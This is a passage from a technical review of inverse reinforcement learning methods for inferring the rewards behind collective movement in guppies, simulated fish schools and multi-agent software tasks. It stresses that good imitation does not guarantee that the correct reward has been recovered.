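If no agent ever enters a state, the most likely cost-to-go for that state is infinite, because raising it always improves the fit. Todorov left such states blank. Schafer and colleagues instead used a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different costs are before anyone looks at the data. They wrote the costs-to-go as a weighted sum of features and gave the weights a normal prior centred on zero, whose spread they estimated along with the weights. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior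 distribution that is narrow for states the agents often enter and wide for the others.

They used two kinds of features. With the first, every state has its own weight. With the second, each feature covers a patch of neighbouring states, which smooths the costs and reduces the number of weights.

The posterior shows which costs could plausibly have produced the recorded behaviour, which is useful because many rewards can fit the same data. However, it treats the passive dynamics and the list of states as fixed, so it leaves out any uncertainty about them. If either is wrong, the posterior can be narrow and still centred on the wrong costs.

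### Particles with known costs

Schafer and colleagues first tested the method on simulated particles in the Vicsek model, using the 36 bins of misalignment from the 2017 swarm study. They set the immediate cost to 0 in the bin centred on 0°, 2.5 in the bins on either side, 4 in the next pair and 5 everywhere else. For the passive dynamics, they assumed a particle turns by a random angle of up to 60° in either direction, with noise of 10°.

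They calculated the true costs-to-go from these. Bins with the same immediate cost of 5 had different costs-to-go, because a particle facing the wrong way needs more steps to turn round. They then simulated 200 particles for 100 steps and tried to recover the costs from the transitions alone.

All versions of the method recovered the relative costs-to-go, and the immediate costs calculated from them generally matched the true ones. Uncertainty was greatest at large misalignments, where data were sparse. No particle entered four of the bins near 180°, so the estimates there came entirely from the prior and the smoothing.

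Schafer and colleagues conclude that the method can recover the magnitude of the costs, but this is true only of the differences between costs. As with the agent at the fork, any constant added to all the costs remains unknown.

Large differences in cost-to-go are also hard to recover. *Alternative Learning Strategies for Spatio-temporal Processes of Complex Animal Behavior* (Schafer, 2020) used costs of 0, 25, 50 and 100 in an earlier version of the test, and the estimates fell well short of the true costs-to-go. Schafer suspected that the unknown constant was responsible. A simpler explanation is that raising a state's cost-to-go by 25 makes a particle about 70 billion times less likely to enter it. In 20,000 transitions, such a state looks the same as one whose cost-to-go is raised by 50 or 100.

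The test is a good check of the algorithm, and the pigeon study had nothing like it. But Schafer and colleagues drew the particles' movements from the model's own optimal policy, not from the Vicsek rule, and gave the method the correct passive dynamics. The test therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, and they may not hold for fish.

### Ten guppies and a shaded corner

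The guppy films come from *Distinguishing Social from Nonsocial Navigation in Moving Animal Groups* (Bode, Franks and colleagues, 2012). Bode and colleagues wanted to tell whether animals that travel together are responding to one another or are each heading for the same place. They put gravel and shade in one corner of a square tank, released ten guppies of the same sex in the opposite corner, and filmed them from above at 10 frames per second. They ran 26 trials, 12 with females and 14 with males. The published tracks begin when all the fish are moving and end when the first one reaches the shelter, after 20 to 285 frames.

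Schafer and colleagues described each guppy's state by two angles:

- Local misalignment is the angle between the fish's heading and the average heading of all ten fish.
- Target misalignment is the angle between the fish's heading and the direction of the shelter.

They divided each of the two angles into 36 bins of 10°, which gives 1,296 states. All the fish shared one cost function, and future costs counted in full. The 26 trials contained 7,816 different transitions, out of almost 1.7 million possible pairs of states.

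For the main fit, Schafer and colleagues assumed uniform passive dynamics, under which a guppy that makes no effort is equally likely to be in any of the 1,296 states a tenth of a second later. In the resulting map, low costs-to-go were concentrated around a local misalignment of 0° but spread over a wide range of target misalignments. They concluded that the guppies "value collective movement more than targeted movement toward shelter".

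### What the cost map measures

With uniform passive dynamics, p(s′|s) is the same for every pair of states and cancels out of the choice rule:

u(s′|s) = exp(−v(s′)) / Σ exp(−v(s″)), summing over all states s″.

The current state no longer appears, so the model gives the same predictions for a fish that is facing the group's way and one that is facing backwards. The best-fitting cost-to-go, before the prior and any smoothing, is

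v(s′) = −log(share of transitions that end in s′) + constant.

The map is therefore a histogram of the guppies' headings on a logarithmic scale. A state that the fish enter ten times as often has a cost-to-go that is 2.3 lower. Z is also the same for every state, so the immediate cost equals the cost-to-go apart from a constant, and looking ahead has no effect. The finding is then that guppies were more often roughly parallel to the group than pointed at the shelter, which is worth knowing but can be shown without a reward function.

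In the earlier analysis, Schafer mistakenly recorded a heading of 0° for any fish that did not move between frames. This made one combination of angles artificially common, and the costs dipped at target misalignments of 125° to 135°, as if guppies liked to swim with the shelter behind them. Schafer found the cause, and the published version reports no such dip, but a less obvious quirk of the recordings could be mistaken for a preference in the same way.

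### The choice of passive dynamics

Schafer and colleagues tested how much the uniform assumption mattered by repeating the fit with a random walk, in which each angle changes by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 90°. The costs-to-go were similar. This is limited evidence that the choice of assumption doesn't matter, because the two assumptions are themselves similar. Under the random walk, a change of 90° within a tenth of a second is still 61% as likely as no change.

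Real fish tend to keep moving in the same direction. Russell, Hanks and Haran (2015), in *Dynamic Models of Animal Movement with Spatial Point Process Interactions*, modelled one of the same guppy trials and found that a fish's velocity at one moment helps predict its velocity at the next. This persistence could greatly change the inferred costs.

Suppose a fish is either aligned with its group or not. From one frame to the next, an aligned fish stays aligned 97.5% of the time and a misaligned fish becomes aligned 10% of the time, so the fish is aligned in 80% of frames. The table shows how much worse misalignment appears under two assumptions about passive motion.

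| Assumed passive motion | Extra cost-to-go of misalignment | Extra immediate cost of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Either state equally likely | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Fish stays in its current state 95% of the time | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The recorded behaviour is the same in both rows. If fish are naturally slow to change direction, a very small dislike of misalignment is enough to keep them aligned most of the time. The immediate cost falls by a factor of about 18, while the cost-to-go only halves. Schafer and colleagues reported only costs-to-go for the guppies, so their comparison of the two assumptions would have missed much of a change like this. They suggest estimating the passive dynamics from the data in future work.

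Realistic passive dynamics would also have to include the other fish. If nine guppies turn to match a tenth that swims straight on, the tenth fish's local misalignment shrinks even though it has not turned. In the fitted model, this counts as the tenth fish's choice. Todorov notes a related limitation of the framework: an agent's control must be able to produce the same changes of state as chance can. A guppy controls its own heading, but its local misalignment also depends on the other nine fish.

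### Why the shelter might seem to matter less

A fish's target misalignment equals its local misalignment plus the angle between the group's heading and the direction of the shelter, so the two angles are not independent measures of two motives. Anything that turns the whole group away from the shelter widens the spread of target misalignment and leaves local misalignment unchanged.

Guppies that don't care about company could still produce a cost map much like the real one. If ten guppies ignore one another and all swim for the shelter, each with an independent heading error of 30° (one standard deviation), their target misalignments, measured from the shelter's direction, have a spread of 30°. Their local misalignments, measured from the group's average heading, have a spread of about 28.5°, because each fish's error also shifts the average. If the tank walls also deflect all ten fish by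 the same angle, which varies over the journey with a standard deviation of 40°, the target spread grows to 50° while the local spread stays at 28.5°. The cost map would then have a narrow direction and a wide one, as the real map does.

The real data show signs of a shared detour. When Schafer and colleagues averaged the costs over local misalignment, the lowest cost was at a target misalignment between 35° and 55° to one side, rather than at 0°. Their explanation is that many of the fish first crossed the tank to the left and so had to turn right to face the shelter. This is more sensible than the literal reading, that guppies prefer to keep the shelter at an angle to their right. The angle also fits the shape of the tank, since a fish that leaves one corner of a square along a wall has the opposite corner 45° to one side.

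A guppy may follow a wall because walls feel safe, because it cannot see the shelter clearly, or because it is following another guppy. The model cannot distinguish these reasons because its states do not include the fish's position. It also assumes that the shelter affects a fish in the same way everywhere in the tank. A guppy that badly wants shelter but takes an indirect route will appear not to want it much.

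There is better evidence that the guppies respond to one another at all. Russell and colleagues report that the original experimenters calculated a measure of social interaction from the fish's directions of movement and compared the real groups with artificial ones, made by randomly reassigning fish to trials. The real groups scored higher in all but 75 of 10,000 reassignments. Fish in the artificial groups had swum in the same tank with the same shelter, but not together, so the comparison largely controls for a shared route. Fitting the cost map to the artificial groups too would show how much of its shape comes from the tank and how much from company. It would not settle whether company or shelter is the stronger motive, because a guppy can usually satisfy both by following a group that is heading for the shelter. Comparing the two motives requires moments when the group is heading somewhere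 else.

### Alignment and company

The model also equates valuing company with facing the same way as the group. Distance is not part of the state, so a guppy swimming parallel to the others from the far side of the tank counts as perfectly aligned, while one that turns sideways to rejoin them counts as misaligned.

Russell and colleagues took the opposite approach, using a model in which guppies drift towards the shelter and attract or repel one another according to distance alone, with no preference for alignment. The researchers simulated 100 sets of tracks and counted how many pairs of fish were close together. The real fish had more close pairs than a model without interaction could explain, while the model with attraction and repulsion matched the counts at every distance. However, its simulated tracks were less smooth than the real ones.

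Alignment may therefore be a by-product of fish staying close together while moving. *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish* supports this possibility in mosquitofish, another small species. It reports that attraction is important in keeping groups together, but finds only weak evidence that the fish align with their neighbours, even though their headings are highly correlated. Mann, in *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*, points out that many different interaction rules are consistent with the same large-scale pattern. If guppies are like mosquitofish, a cost function built only from angles will assign them a preference for alignment that they do not have. Schafer and colleagues suggest adding distances to the state, which would allow the two explanations to be compared.

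### How certain the ranking is

The posterior could in principle show how confident to be that company outweighs shelter, for example by giving the probability that turning 45° away from the group has a higher cost than turning 45° away from the shelter. The unknown constant would cancel when one cost is subtracted from the other. Schafer and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for each state, but they drew their conclusion from the shape of the average costs and gave no probability for that conclusion.

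The estimated uncertainty is probably also too small. With 1,296 states, they used variational approximation, a fast method that replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution. In the particle test, it gave narrower ranges than the slower sampling method. The model also treats each transition as independent evidence, given the current state. But guppies in the same trial influence one another and successive frames are very similar, so the 26 trials contain much less information than the number of transitions suggests.

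Schafer and colleagues used all 26 trials for fitting. They could have run a simple check by leaving out a few trials, using the fitted costs to predict the headings of the guppies in them, and comparing the accuracy with that of a model based only on persistence. They released animations of guppies simulated from the learned costs, but did not measure how closely these matched the real fish.

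## Simulated fish: rewards represented by neural networks

The guppy model described each fish by two angles, and a fuller description would have produced too many states. Describing each of seven neighbours by five numbers, with ten bins per number, would give 10³⁵ states. A neural network can represent the reward without bins, as in Yu and colleagues' swarm experiments. Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to infer a reward for simulated fish that swim round in a ring. *Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* (2025) applies IRL to swimmers that had first learned to swim efficiently in simulated water.

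If a neural network represents the reward, researchers don't have to guess in advance whether the reward contains a squared distance or the cosine of an angle, but nobody can identify a motive from the network's weights. The network that Wälchli and colleagues used has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 6,700 parameters, none of which corresponds to a simple motive such as "stay close".

### Guided cost learning

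Wälchli and colleagues adapted guided cost learning, a method for robot arms from Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*. It keeps the maximum-entropy model, whose normaliser Z adds up exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory τ, where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The pigeon study approximated this sum with a bell curve around the recorded flight. Guided cost learning estimates it from M sampled trajectories:

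Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ),

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces τ. Dividing by q, which is known as importance weighting, stops the sampler's favourite trajectories from counting too much.

In the earlier fork example, left has a reward of 1 and right has a reward of 0, so Z is e¹ + e⁰, or about 3.72. Suppose the sampler goes left 90% of the time. Each left sample then contributes 2.72/0.9 = 3.02 and each right sample contributes 1/0.1 = 10, which average out to 3.72 in the long run. Small samples give erratic estimates because right samples are rare but contribute much more. If the sampler instead goes left about 73% of the time, as the maximum-entropy model predicts for these rewards, every sample contributes 3.72.

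The best sampler is therefore the policy that the current reward implies. Nobody knows that policy at the start, so the method learns it and the reward together:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the stock of samples.
2. Adjust the reward network so that the recorded trajectories earn more and the sampled ones earn less, with each sample weighted by exp(R)/q.
3. Improve the policy a little by forward reinforcement learning on the new reward.
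4. Go back to step 1.

The method is computationally feasible for complicated bodies because each round takes only a small step towards solving the forward problem instead of solving it completely. It doesn't require a formula for how the world responds to an action, but the learner must be able to act in that world. Finn and colleagues had a real robot for this, whereas for real fish someone would first have to build a good simulator.

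Finn and colleagues' robot learned to pour almonds from one cup into another after people had guided its arm through the movement 25 to 30 times. It succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with the neural cost function, but never with a simpler one that lacked the network's hidden layers. Some tasks therefore need the flexibility of a neural network, but this flexibility also makes the inverse problem more ambiguous. Finn and colleagues added penalties that favoured costs which changed smoothly and fell steadily as the task progressed. When they tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, the problem was too underdetermined to solve.

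The 84.7% success rate came from a policy that trained on new cup positions while the cost function was still being adjusted. When Finn and colleagues froze the learned cost and trained a policy on it from scratch, the success rate fell to 34%. They concluded that for complex skills, the learned costs "tend to explain the demonstrations only locally". In such cases they advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which works for an engineer but not for a biologist who wants to learn the cost itself.

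### From one robot to a school

Wälchli and colleagues combined guided cost learning with a multi-agent learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, which reduces the need for computationally intensive simulation. All the fish share one reward network and one policy network, and each fish acts only on what it perceives nearby. The "individual" rewards in the paper's title are therefore the values of one shared function at each fish's position.

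Two parts of the method rest on slightly different assumptions about what a fish wants. When the algorithm adjusts the reward, it scores each fish's trajectory separately by that fish's own total reward. When it improves the policy, the stated aim is to maximise the average value over all the fish. These aims can conflict if one fish can gain at another's expense, as with the birds at the two feeders.

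The importance weights also become very sensitive to small policy changes over long runs. A trajectory's probability is a product over 1,000 steps, so a policy that makes each action 1% more likely makes the whole trajectory about 21,000 times as likely. Total rewards are also exponentiated, so before weighting, a trajectory that earns 500 counts almost 500 million times as much as one that earns 480. As a result, a few trajectories can easily dominate an update.

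The method also requires a probability for the recorded fish's behaviour, but it assumes their policy is unknown. Wälchli and colleagues therefore approximated the policy with a linear rule plus normally distributed noise, although a nonlinear rule generated the data.

They acknowledge that success and speed depend heavily on the settings, and their search for good ones took 144 runs of up to 24 hours each. The choice of settings also matters for interpretation, since different settings could produce different rewards that imitate the fish equally well. Comparing the rewards from several successful runs would be an easy way to check this.

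### A school that swims in circles

The data came from a standard model of fish schooling, in which every fish has three spherical zones around it. Its behaviour depends on who is in them:

- If any fish are in the innermost zone, the zone of repulsion, it aims directly away from them and ignores everyone else.
- Otherwise, it takes the average heading of the fish in the next zone, the zone of orientation, and the average direction towards the fish in the outermost zone, the zone of attraction. It gives the two equal weight and aims between them.

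The fish then turns towards its chosen direction, with some random error, and moves forward at constant speed. Depending on the radii of the zones, the group swarms in disorder, swims in parallel as a school, or mills (circles round a common centre). The rule contains no instruction to circle, so milling is a clear case of emergent behaviour.

Two order parameters distinguish these patterns. Polarisation is the one from the Vicsek experiment. Rotation is

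R = | Σ ûᵢ × v̂ᵢ | / N,

where ûᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the group's centre to fish i, v̂ᵢ is the fish's heading, N is the number of fish and × is the cross product. Take four fish to the north, east, south and west of a centre. If all of them circle clockwise, the rotation is 1 and the polarisation is 0. If all of them swim north, the rotation is 0 and the polarisation is 1.

Wälchli and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find the radii that maximised rotation. They then simulated 25 fish in runs of 1,000 steps and kept 50 runs with an average rotation above 0.80. This selection could distort the inferred reward. If the same rule sometimes fails to produce a mill, the data omit those failures and make the fish seem more inclined to mill than they are.

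Each learner observed the distances and angles to its seven nearest neighbours and the angles between their headings and its own. It did not observe the centre of the mill. Its action was a change of direction of up to 4°.

Training took five million steps. After about one million, the average rotation levelled off at about 0.8, compared with roughly 0.15 for 25 fish with random positions and headings. Some of the learned mills stayed in place and others drifted sideways, as in the data. The simulated fish reproduce the pattern well, although none of them can see all of it. Similar rotation values don't guarantee similar movement, however, because a rotation of 0.8 could mean that every fish swims 37° off a perfect circle, or that nine in ten circle perfectly while the tenth circles in the opposite direction.

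The result is also better evidence about the policy than about the reward. Wälchli and colleagues measured the rotation of a policy that had trained alongside the changing reward. They did not freeze the final reward and train new fish on it, the step where the almond-pouring robot's success rate fell. They also did not try the reward with more fish, faster fish or fish that could turn more sharply. They say they aimed to show that the reward is the most transferable part of a decision process, but the fish experiment did not test transfer.

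### Turning one fish at a time

Wälchli and colleagues examined what the network had learned by turning one fish at a time through every angle in the horizontal plane in a simulated run and recalculating that fish's reward. At the first step, when the fish were arranged randomly, turning a fish had little effect on its reward. By step 500, when the fish had formed a mill, the reward was at its highest and most sensitive to turning. They concluded that the fish "converge to their preferred configuration".

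The reward is probably flat at the start of the trajectories because of how the network is trained. The network learns from the difference between recorded and sampled trajectories, and both begin with the same kind of random arrangement. Recorded and sampled fish receive the same reward for that arrangement, so training has almost no effect on its value. The flatness therefore doesn't show whether a fish in a disordered group prefers some headings to others. The fish's actual rule responds to its neighbours at the first step just as it does later.

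Sensitivity in the established mill is more informative, but several motives would produce it. A fish that wants to circle loses by turning round, and so does one that only wants to match its nearest neighbours. A more telling probe would place the same fish in a parallel school and calculate its reward there. If the school scored as highly as the mill, the network would have captured a general liking for company and alignment, and milling would be a by-product. If the school scored badly, the network might simply have learned what a mill looks like from inside. (The second outcome would be harder to interpret, because the network's output may be arbitrary in arrangements that it rarely met in training.)

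The recorded fish's rewards suggest that the network does little more than recognise milling. Wälchli and colleagues limited the reward at each step to between −0.5 and 0.5 because this made training converge faster, so a fish can receive at most 500 over 1,000 steps. The recorded fish received about 500, which means they got nearly the maximum at nearly every step and the network hardly distinguished between them. Such a reward is close to a label for whether behaviour looks like the recordings.

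The same ceiling appeared in a test with a true reward. Before turning to fish, Wälchli and colleagues tried the method on three simulated bodies whose reward depended on the distance covered, minus a penalty for effort. For two of them, a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, the imitators reached 95% of the best true return. For a two-legged walker they reached only 65%, yet the walker's policy earned the full 500 under the learned reward. The learned reward could therefore rise no further, although the walker was still a third short of the demonstrators. A similar failure would go undetected in the fish because they, like the Vicsek particles, have no true reward to compare against.

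Wälchli and colleagues acknowledge that the network is hard to interpret. They also point out that the researcher still has to choose the states and actions, so the network removes only some of the guesswork. It can combine the 35 numbers in any way, but it can't learn a reward that depends on anything else.

### Swimmers in simulated water

The zone model leaves out water, which is one of the main reasons a real fish's neighbours might matter to it, because each fish leaves a wake that can help or hinder the next. The 2025 paper on artificial swimmers simulates four of them in a two-dimensional viscous flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The demonstrators were trained by forward reinforcement learning to maximise swimming efficiency, which is roughly how much useful motion a swimmer gets for its energy. Researchers in Koumoutsakos's group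 had earlier trained simulated fish to exploit one another's vortices, as Ulmer (2018) reported for the Swiss supercomputing centre.

The simulated fish were maximising a quantity that the researchers knew. The researchers inferred rewards for individuals and for the group from the fish's trajectories, then interpreted the results with sensitivity analysis and symbolic regression. They report that the method can extract a reward function from efficient swimming patterns, and consider it ready for data from natural swimmers.

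We can tell from behaviour whether a swimmer is maximising its own reward or the group's only when the two rewards favour different actions. Suppose the leading swimmer can change its stroke to raise a follower's efficiency by 10 points while lowering its own by 5. It will do so only if it values the group's average efficiency, not just its own. But if the leader's own most efficient stroke is also best for the follower, both rewards predict the same swimming, so efficient trajectories alone can't show whose efficiency the swimmers were maximising.

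The objective can just as easily be confused with the means of achieving it. Suppose that, at one water speed, a swimmer saves the most energy 1.5 body lengths behind its neighbour. A reward for staying at that distance would reproduce its track very well. If the water slowed down and the best distance became 2 body lengths, a swimmer rewarded for efficiency would move back, while one rewarded for staying 1.5 lengths behind would not. Like the worm's value function, the distance reward describes a strategy, and only a change of conditions would show that it is not the real objective.

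Such changes are easy to make in a simulator, which can also calculate energy use at every step. A camera above a tank records neither the flow nor the energy each fish uses. A reward network that receives only positions and headings can represent efficiency only through the positions and headings that happened to be efficient in the recordings.

### From a network to a formula

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, for example by turning a single fish in the mill, and measures how much the output changes. It can show that the network responds strongly to, say, the distance to the nearest neighbour, but it cannot show the form of that response or how it depends on the other inputs.

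Symbolic regression aims to replace the network with a formula. The researcher chooses a set of inputs, records the network's output for each and searches for a short expression that gives nearly the same numbers. Search programs typically start with random expressions, keep the most accurate and combine or alter them. Trying every formula is impractical because, with 35 inputs and the four arithmetic operations, there are about 79 trillion ways to write a formula with just five operations, although many are equivalent. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) notes that the search space grows exponentially and that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to find the best formula. Failure to find a simple formula therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

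The search also has to balance a formula's accuracy against its length. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) describes distilling networks that represent learning algorithms, rather than rewards, into formulas. The most accurate formula consistently gave better results in use than the one selected by the search program's own balance of accuracy and simplicity. A biologist looking for an explanation might well prefer a shorter formula, which would be easier to understand but further from what the network does.

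How well a formula fits depends on where the researcher samples the network. On the milling recordings, the learned reward is close to 0.5 almost everywhere, so the formula "reward = 0.5" would fit almost perfectly but explain nothing. Finding a useful formula also requires examples of bad arrangements, but the network learned about those only from the mistakes that earlier policies happened to make.

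Formulas that agree on the sampled inputs can also disagree elsewhere. Suppose a fish's reward is the cosine of its misalignment θ, and the samples only cover angles up to 20°. The formula 1 − θ²/2, with θ in radians, differs from the cosine by less than 0.001 in that range. At 180°, however, the cosine is −1 and 1 − θ²/2 is about −3.9. The two formulas would lead a reader to different conclusions about how strongly the reward discourages facing backwards, and the data support neither conclusion because they include no angles near 180°.

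Even a formula that matches the network perfectly describes only the network, so if the network has learned the fish's true reward plus a shaping term, the formula will include the shaping term. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before interpreting it, and reports that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand. This removes some of the clutter, but it is the researcher who prefers the simplest of the equivalent rewards, and the fish's behaviour gives no reason to do so.

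A formula provides a definite hypothesis. To test whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, a researcher can freeze it, train new swimmers on it from scratch and see whether they swim like the demonstrators. Removing a term and training again would show whether that term matters. A researcher can also use the formula to predict behaviour under new conditions, such as a different speed or a fifth swimmer, and check those predictions by experiment. All of this is possible with the original network too, but a network gives little indication of which new conditions are worth trying.

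Other researchers avoid distillation by searching for a readable reward from the start. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for forward reinforcement learning, using small trees of arithmetic and logical operators instead of networks with thousands of parameters. *GRACE* (2025) does it for IRL, using a language model that writes the reward as code and improves it by evolutionary search. On simple single-agent navigation tasks, the search could recover the underlying reward from demonstrations.

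A reward written as readable code can still contain terms that don't describe what the demonstrator wants. In a long task with two doors, the learning agent sometimes got stuck even with a correct reward, so the researchers had the language model add shaping terms that rewarded progress along the way. The shaped reward was easier to learn from, but anyone using it to understand the demonstrator's preferences would have to work out which terms described the goal and which only helped the learner.

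## Trained software agents: testing against rewards that are known

GRACE could confirm that its search had found the right reward because its researchers had written that reward themselves. Groups of software agents allow the same check. Researchers write a reward for each agent, train the agents by forward reinforcement learning and record what they do. They then give an IRL method only the recordings and compare the rewards it infers with the ones they wrote. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a flock, though passing it doesn't guarantee success with animals, whose reasoning nobody programmed.

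### A discriminator for each agent

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, a method that infers a separate reward for each agent. Most earlier multi-agent methods assumed that the agents cooperate fully, that two agents play a zero-sum game, or that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features. MA-AIRL assumes none of these, and it also works without known transition probabilities, as long as the learners can practise in a simulator.

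The method begins with a new kind of noisy equilibrium, defined by a hypothetical process in which agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent chooses its action by the softmax rule, given the others' current actions. If they kept revising forever, each joint action would come up a fixed share of the time, and those shares are the equilibrium. In a game with several steps, the same process runs at each step, working backwards from the last, with Q in place of the immediate reward.

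Suppose two birds each earn 1 for turning the same way and 0 otherwise, with the noise level at 1. In the new equilibrium, a bird that revises its choice matches the other 73% of the time, so the pair agrees that often. In a quantal response equilibrium, each bird chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the pair agrees only half the time. The new equilibrium therefore allows for coordination that independent choices can't produce.

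Computing these long-run shares is impractical in a large game. Yu and colleagues instead score a candidate reward by multiplying together the probabilities it implies for each agent's action, given what the others did at the same moment. They prove that this shortcut, known as pseudolikelihood, leads to the same answer with unlimited data, provided that the demonstrators are in this equilibrium.

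That condition matters. Take an agent A at the fork that earns 1.25 for going left in B's company and nothing for going left alone. If A has to choose before it sees what B does, it goes left 73% of the time whether or not B turns out to do the same. The shortcut treats this as evidence that A saw B's choice and ignored it, and so assigns going left a reward of 1 in both cases. A sociable agent comes out as indifferent to company. (In the algorithm itself, each agent's estimated reward depends on the state and that agent's own action, so a taste for company can appear only through the state, for example through the agents' positions.)

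As in the swarm method PS-AIRL, a discriminator and a policy train against each other, but here every agent has its own pair. The discriminator's estimate D, the probability that an action came from the recordings, must have the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where q is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and f is the output of a network. Once the policy is a perfect imitation, the discriminator can do no better than D = 0.5 for everything. An ordinary discriminator then contains no information about the reward. With this form, however, D = 0.5 implies f = log q. For an agent that goes left 73% of the time, f is −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right, and the difference of 1 is the same as the one obtained earlier from the log-odds.

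Since f still mixes immediate reward with future value, Yu and colleagues split it into two networks:

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of a shaping term and are there to absorb one, which leaves g as the estimated reward. Training then runs as a loop:

1. Start each policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the policies together in the simulator and record what happens.
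3. Adjust each agent's discriminator so that it separates the original recordings from the new ones more accurately.
4. Improve each agent's policy by forward reinforcement learning. The reward is the same as in PS-AIRL, which here works out as f − log q.
5. Go back to step 2 until the policies settle.

### Matching behaviour and matching reward

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three small simulated tasks. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker and a listener work together to reach a particular landmark. In keep-away, one agent heads for a target while an adversary tries to infer the target's location from the agent's movements and block the way. The researchers trained demonstrators on the true rewards and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, an imitation method with an ordinary discriminator.

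The first test was of behaviour. It measured how much true reward the imitators earned.

| | Navigation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random actions | −391.3 | −125.8 |

The second test measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. In the communication task, MA-GAIL's agents earned almost exactly as much reward as the demonstrators, yet its reward signal had a correlation of only 0.61 with the true reward. In the navigation task, its correlation started high but fell sharply during training. MA-AIRL's correlation stayed high throughout.

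So a method can get better at imitation while the reward it infers gets worse. The policy learns from a series of changing rewards and keeps what it has learned, so the final reward doesn't need to be informative. Even an informative final reward may be only one of many that lead to the same behaviour. Most of the animal studies described so far used only the first kind of test.

In keep-away, MA-AIRL again recovered the rewards better than MA-GAIL, though far from perfectly:

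| Correlation with the true reward | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, linear | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Agent, rank order | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Adversary, linear | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Adversary, rank order | 0.91 | 0.65 |

A linear correlation of 0.7 means the learned reward accounts for about half of the variation in the true one. The correlation also depends on the behaviour in the sample. A learned reward that only separates competent from random play would correlate well with the true reward over a mixture of the two, but poorly over competent play alone.

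In keep-away, the demonstrator agent earned −6.80 against the demonstrator adversary and −7.37 against the adversary that MA-AIRL had trained. Yu and colleagues count this as a success because the learned adversary is harder to beat. A biologist would count it as an error, because an adversary that outperforms the one it was trained to imitate is not a faithful copy.

The method received no information about which tasks were cooperative, but in those tasks the rewards it learned for different agents were highly correlated. This suggests that IRL can reveal that a group shares a goal, although rewards learned from the same successful runs would probably be somewhat correlated anyway.

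Later methods made the approach faster. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, replaced the forward-learning step with one that reuses stored experience. Their method needed far fewer simulator runs, especially with many agents, and agents trained on its rewards matched the demonstrators better than agents trained on the rewards of earlier methods. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) presents MAMQL, which reached a near-optimal policy two to four times as fast as the methods it was compared with. One of these, MA-AIRL, took about 100,000 episodes in each of three environments. The paper also reports that the squared error between MAMQL's rewards and the true ones was 3 to 300 times lower. *MA-UITD* (2026) works from fixed recordings, without new runs.

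### What teammates believe about each other

All of these methods assume that the agents are in equilibrium, so each agent's expectations about the others are correct. People working together for the first time don't know what to expect of each other. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) presents a method for this case. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others.

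The researcher first writes a short list of profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. The method then goes through the recording step by step and works out what one agent could have concluded about the other. After each action, the probability of a profile m changes by Bayes' rule:

new belief in m ∝ P(action | m) × old belief in m.

In the second phase, the method uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer each agent's reward separately. Whenever it simulates an agent, it draws the teammate's behaviour from the beliefs the agent would have held at that moment.

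Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents. The medic can search for victims, treat them, wait and call for help. The explorer can only move, search and evacuate. Evacuating a victim requires both agents to be in the same place. They set the true reward weights, recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, and inferred the weights under different assumptions about what each agent knew of the other. The table shows the results for the explorer. Its last row sums the differences in how often each feature occurred in the recorded and simulated behaviour. The true weights score 2.25 rather than zero because the runs involve chance, and the opposite weights score 14.84.

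| | True weights | Medic's reward known | Beliefs inferred, true profile listed | Beliefs inferred, true profile not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a teammate calling for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Behavioural difference | 2.25 | 3.06 | 2.13 | 1.26 |

The behaviour is close to the recordings in every column, even where the learned weights are wrong. In the third column of numbers, the explorer's largest learned weight is on calls for help and its smallest is on evacuation, although evacuation has the largest true weight. Its behaviour is still as close to the recordings as that of an explorer with the true weights. Wu and colleagues describe the weights learned by theory of mind as very close to those learned when the teammate's reward is known. That description fits the medic but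 not the explorer, whose weight on calls for help was 0.01 in one case and 0.62 in the other.

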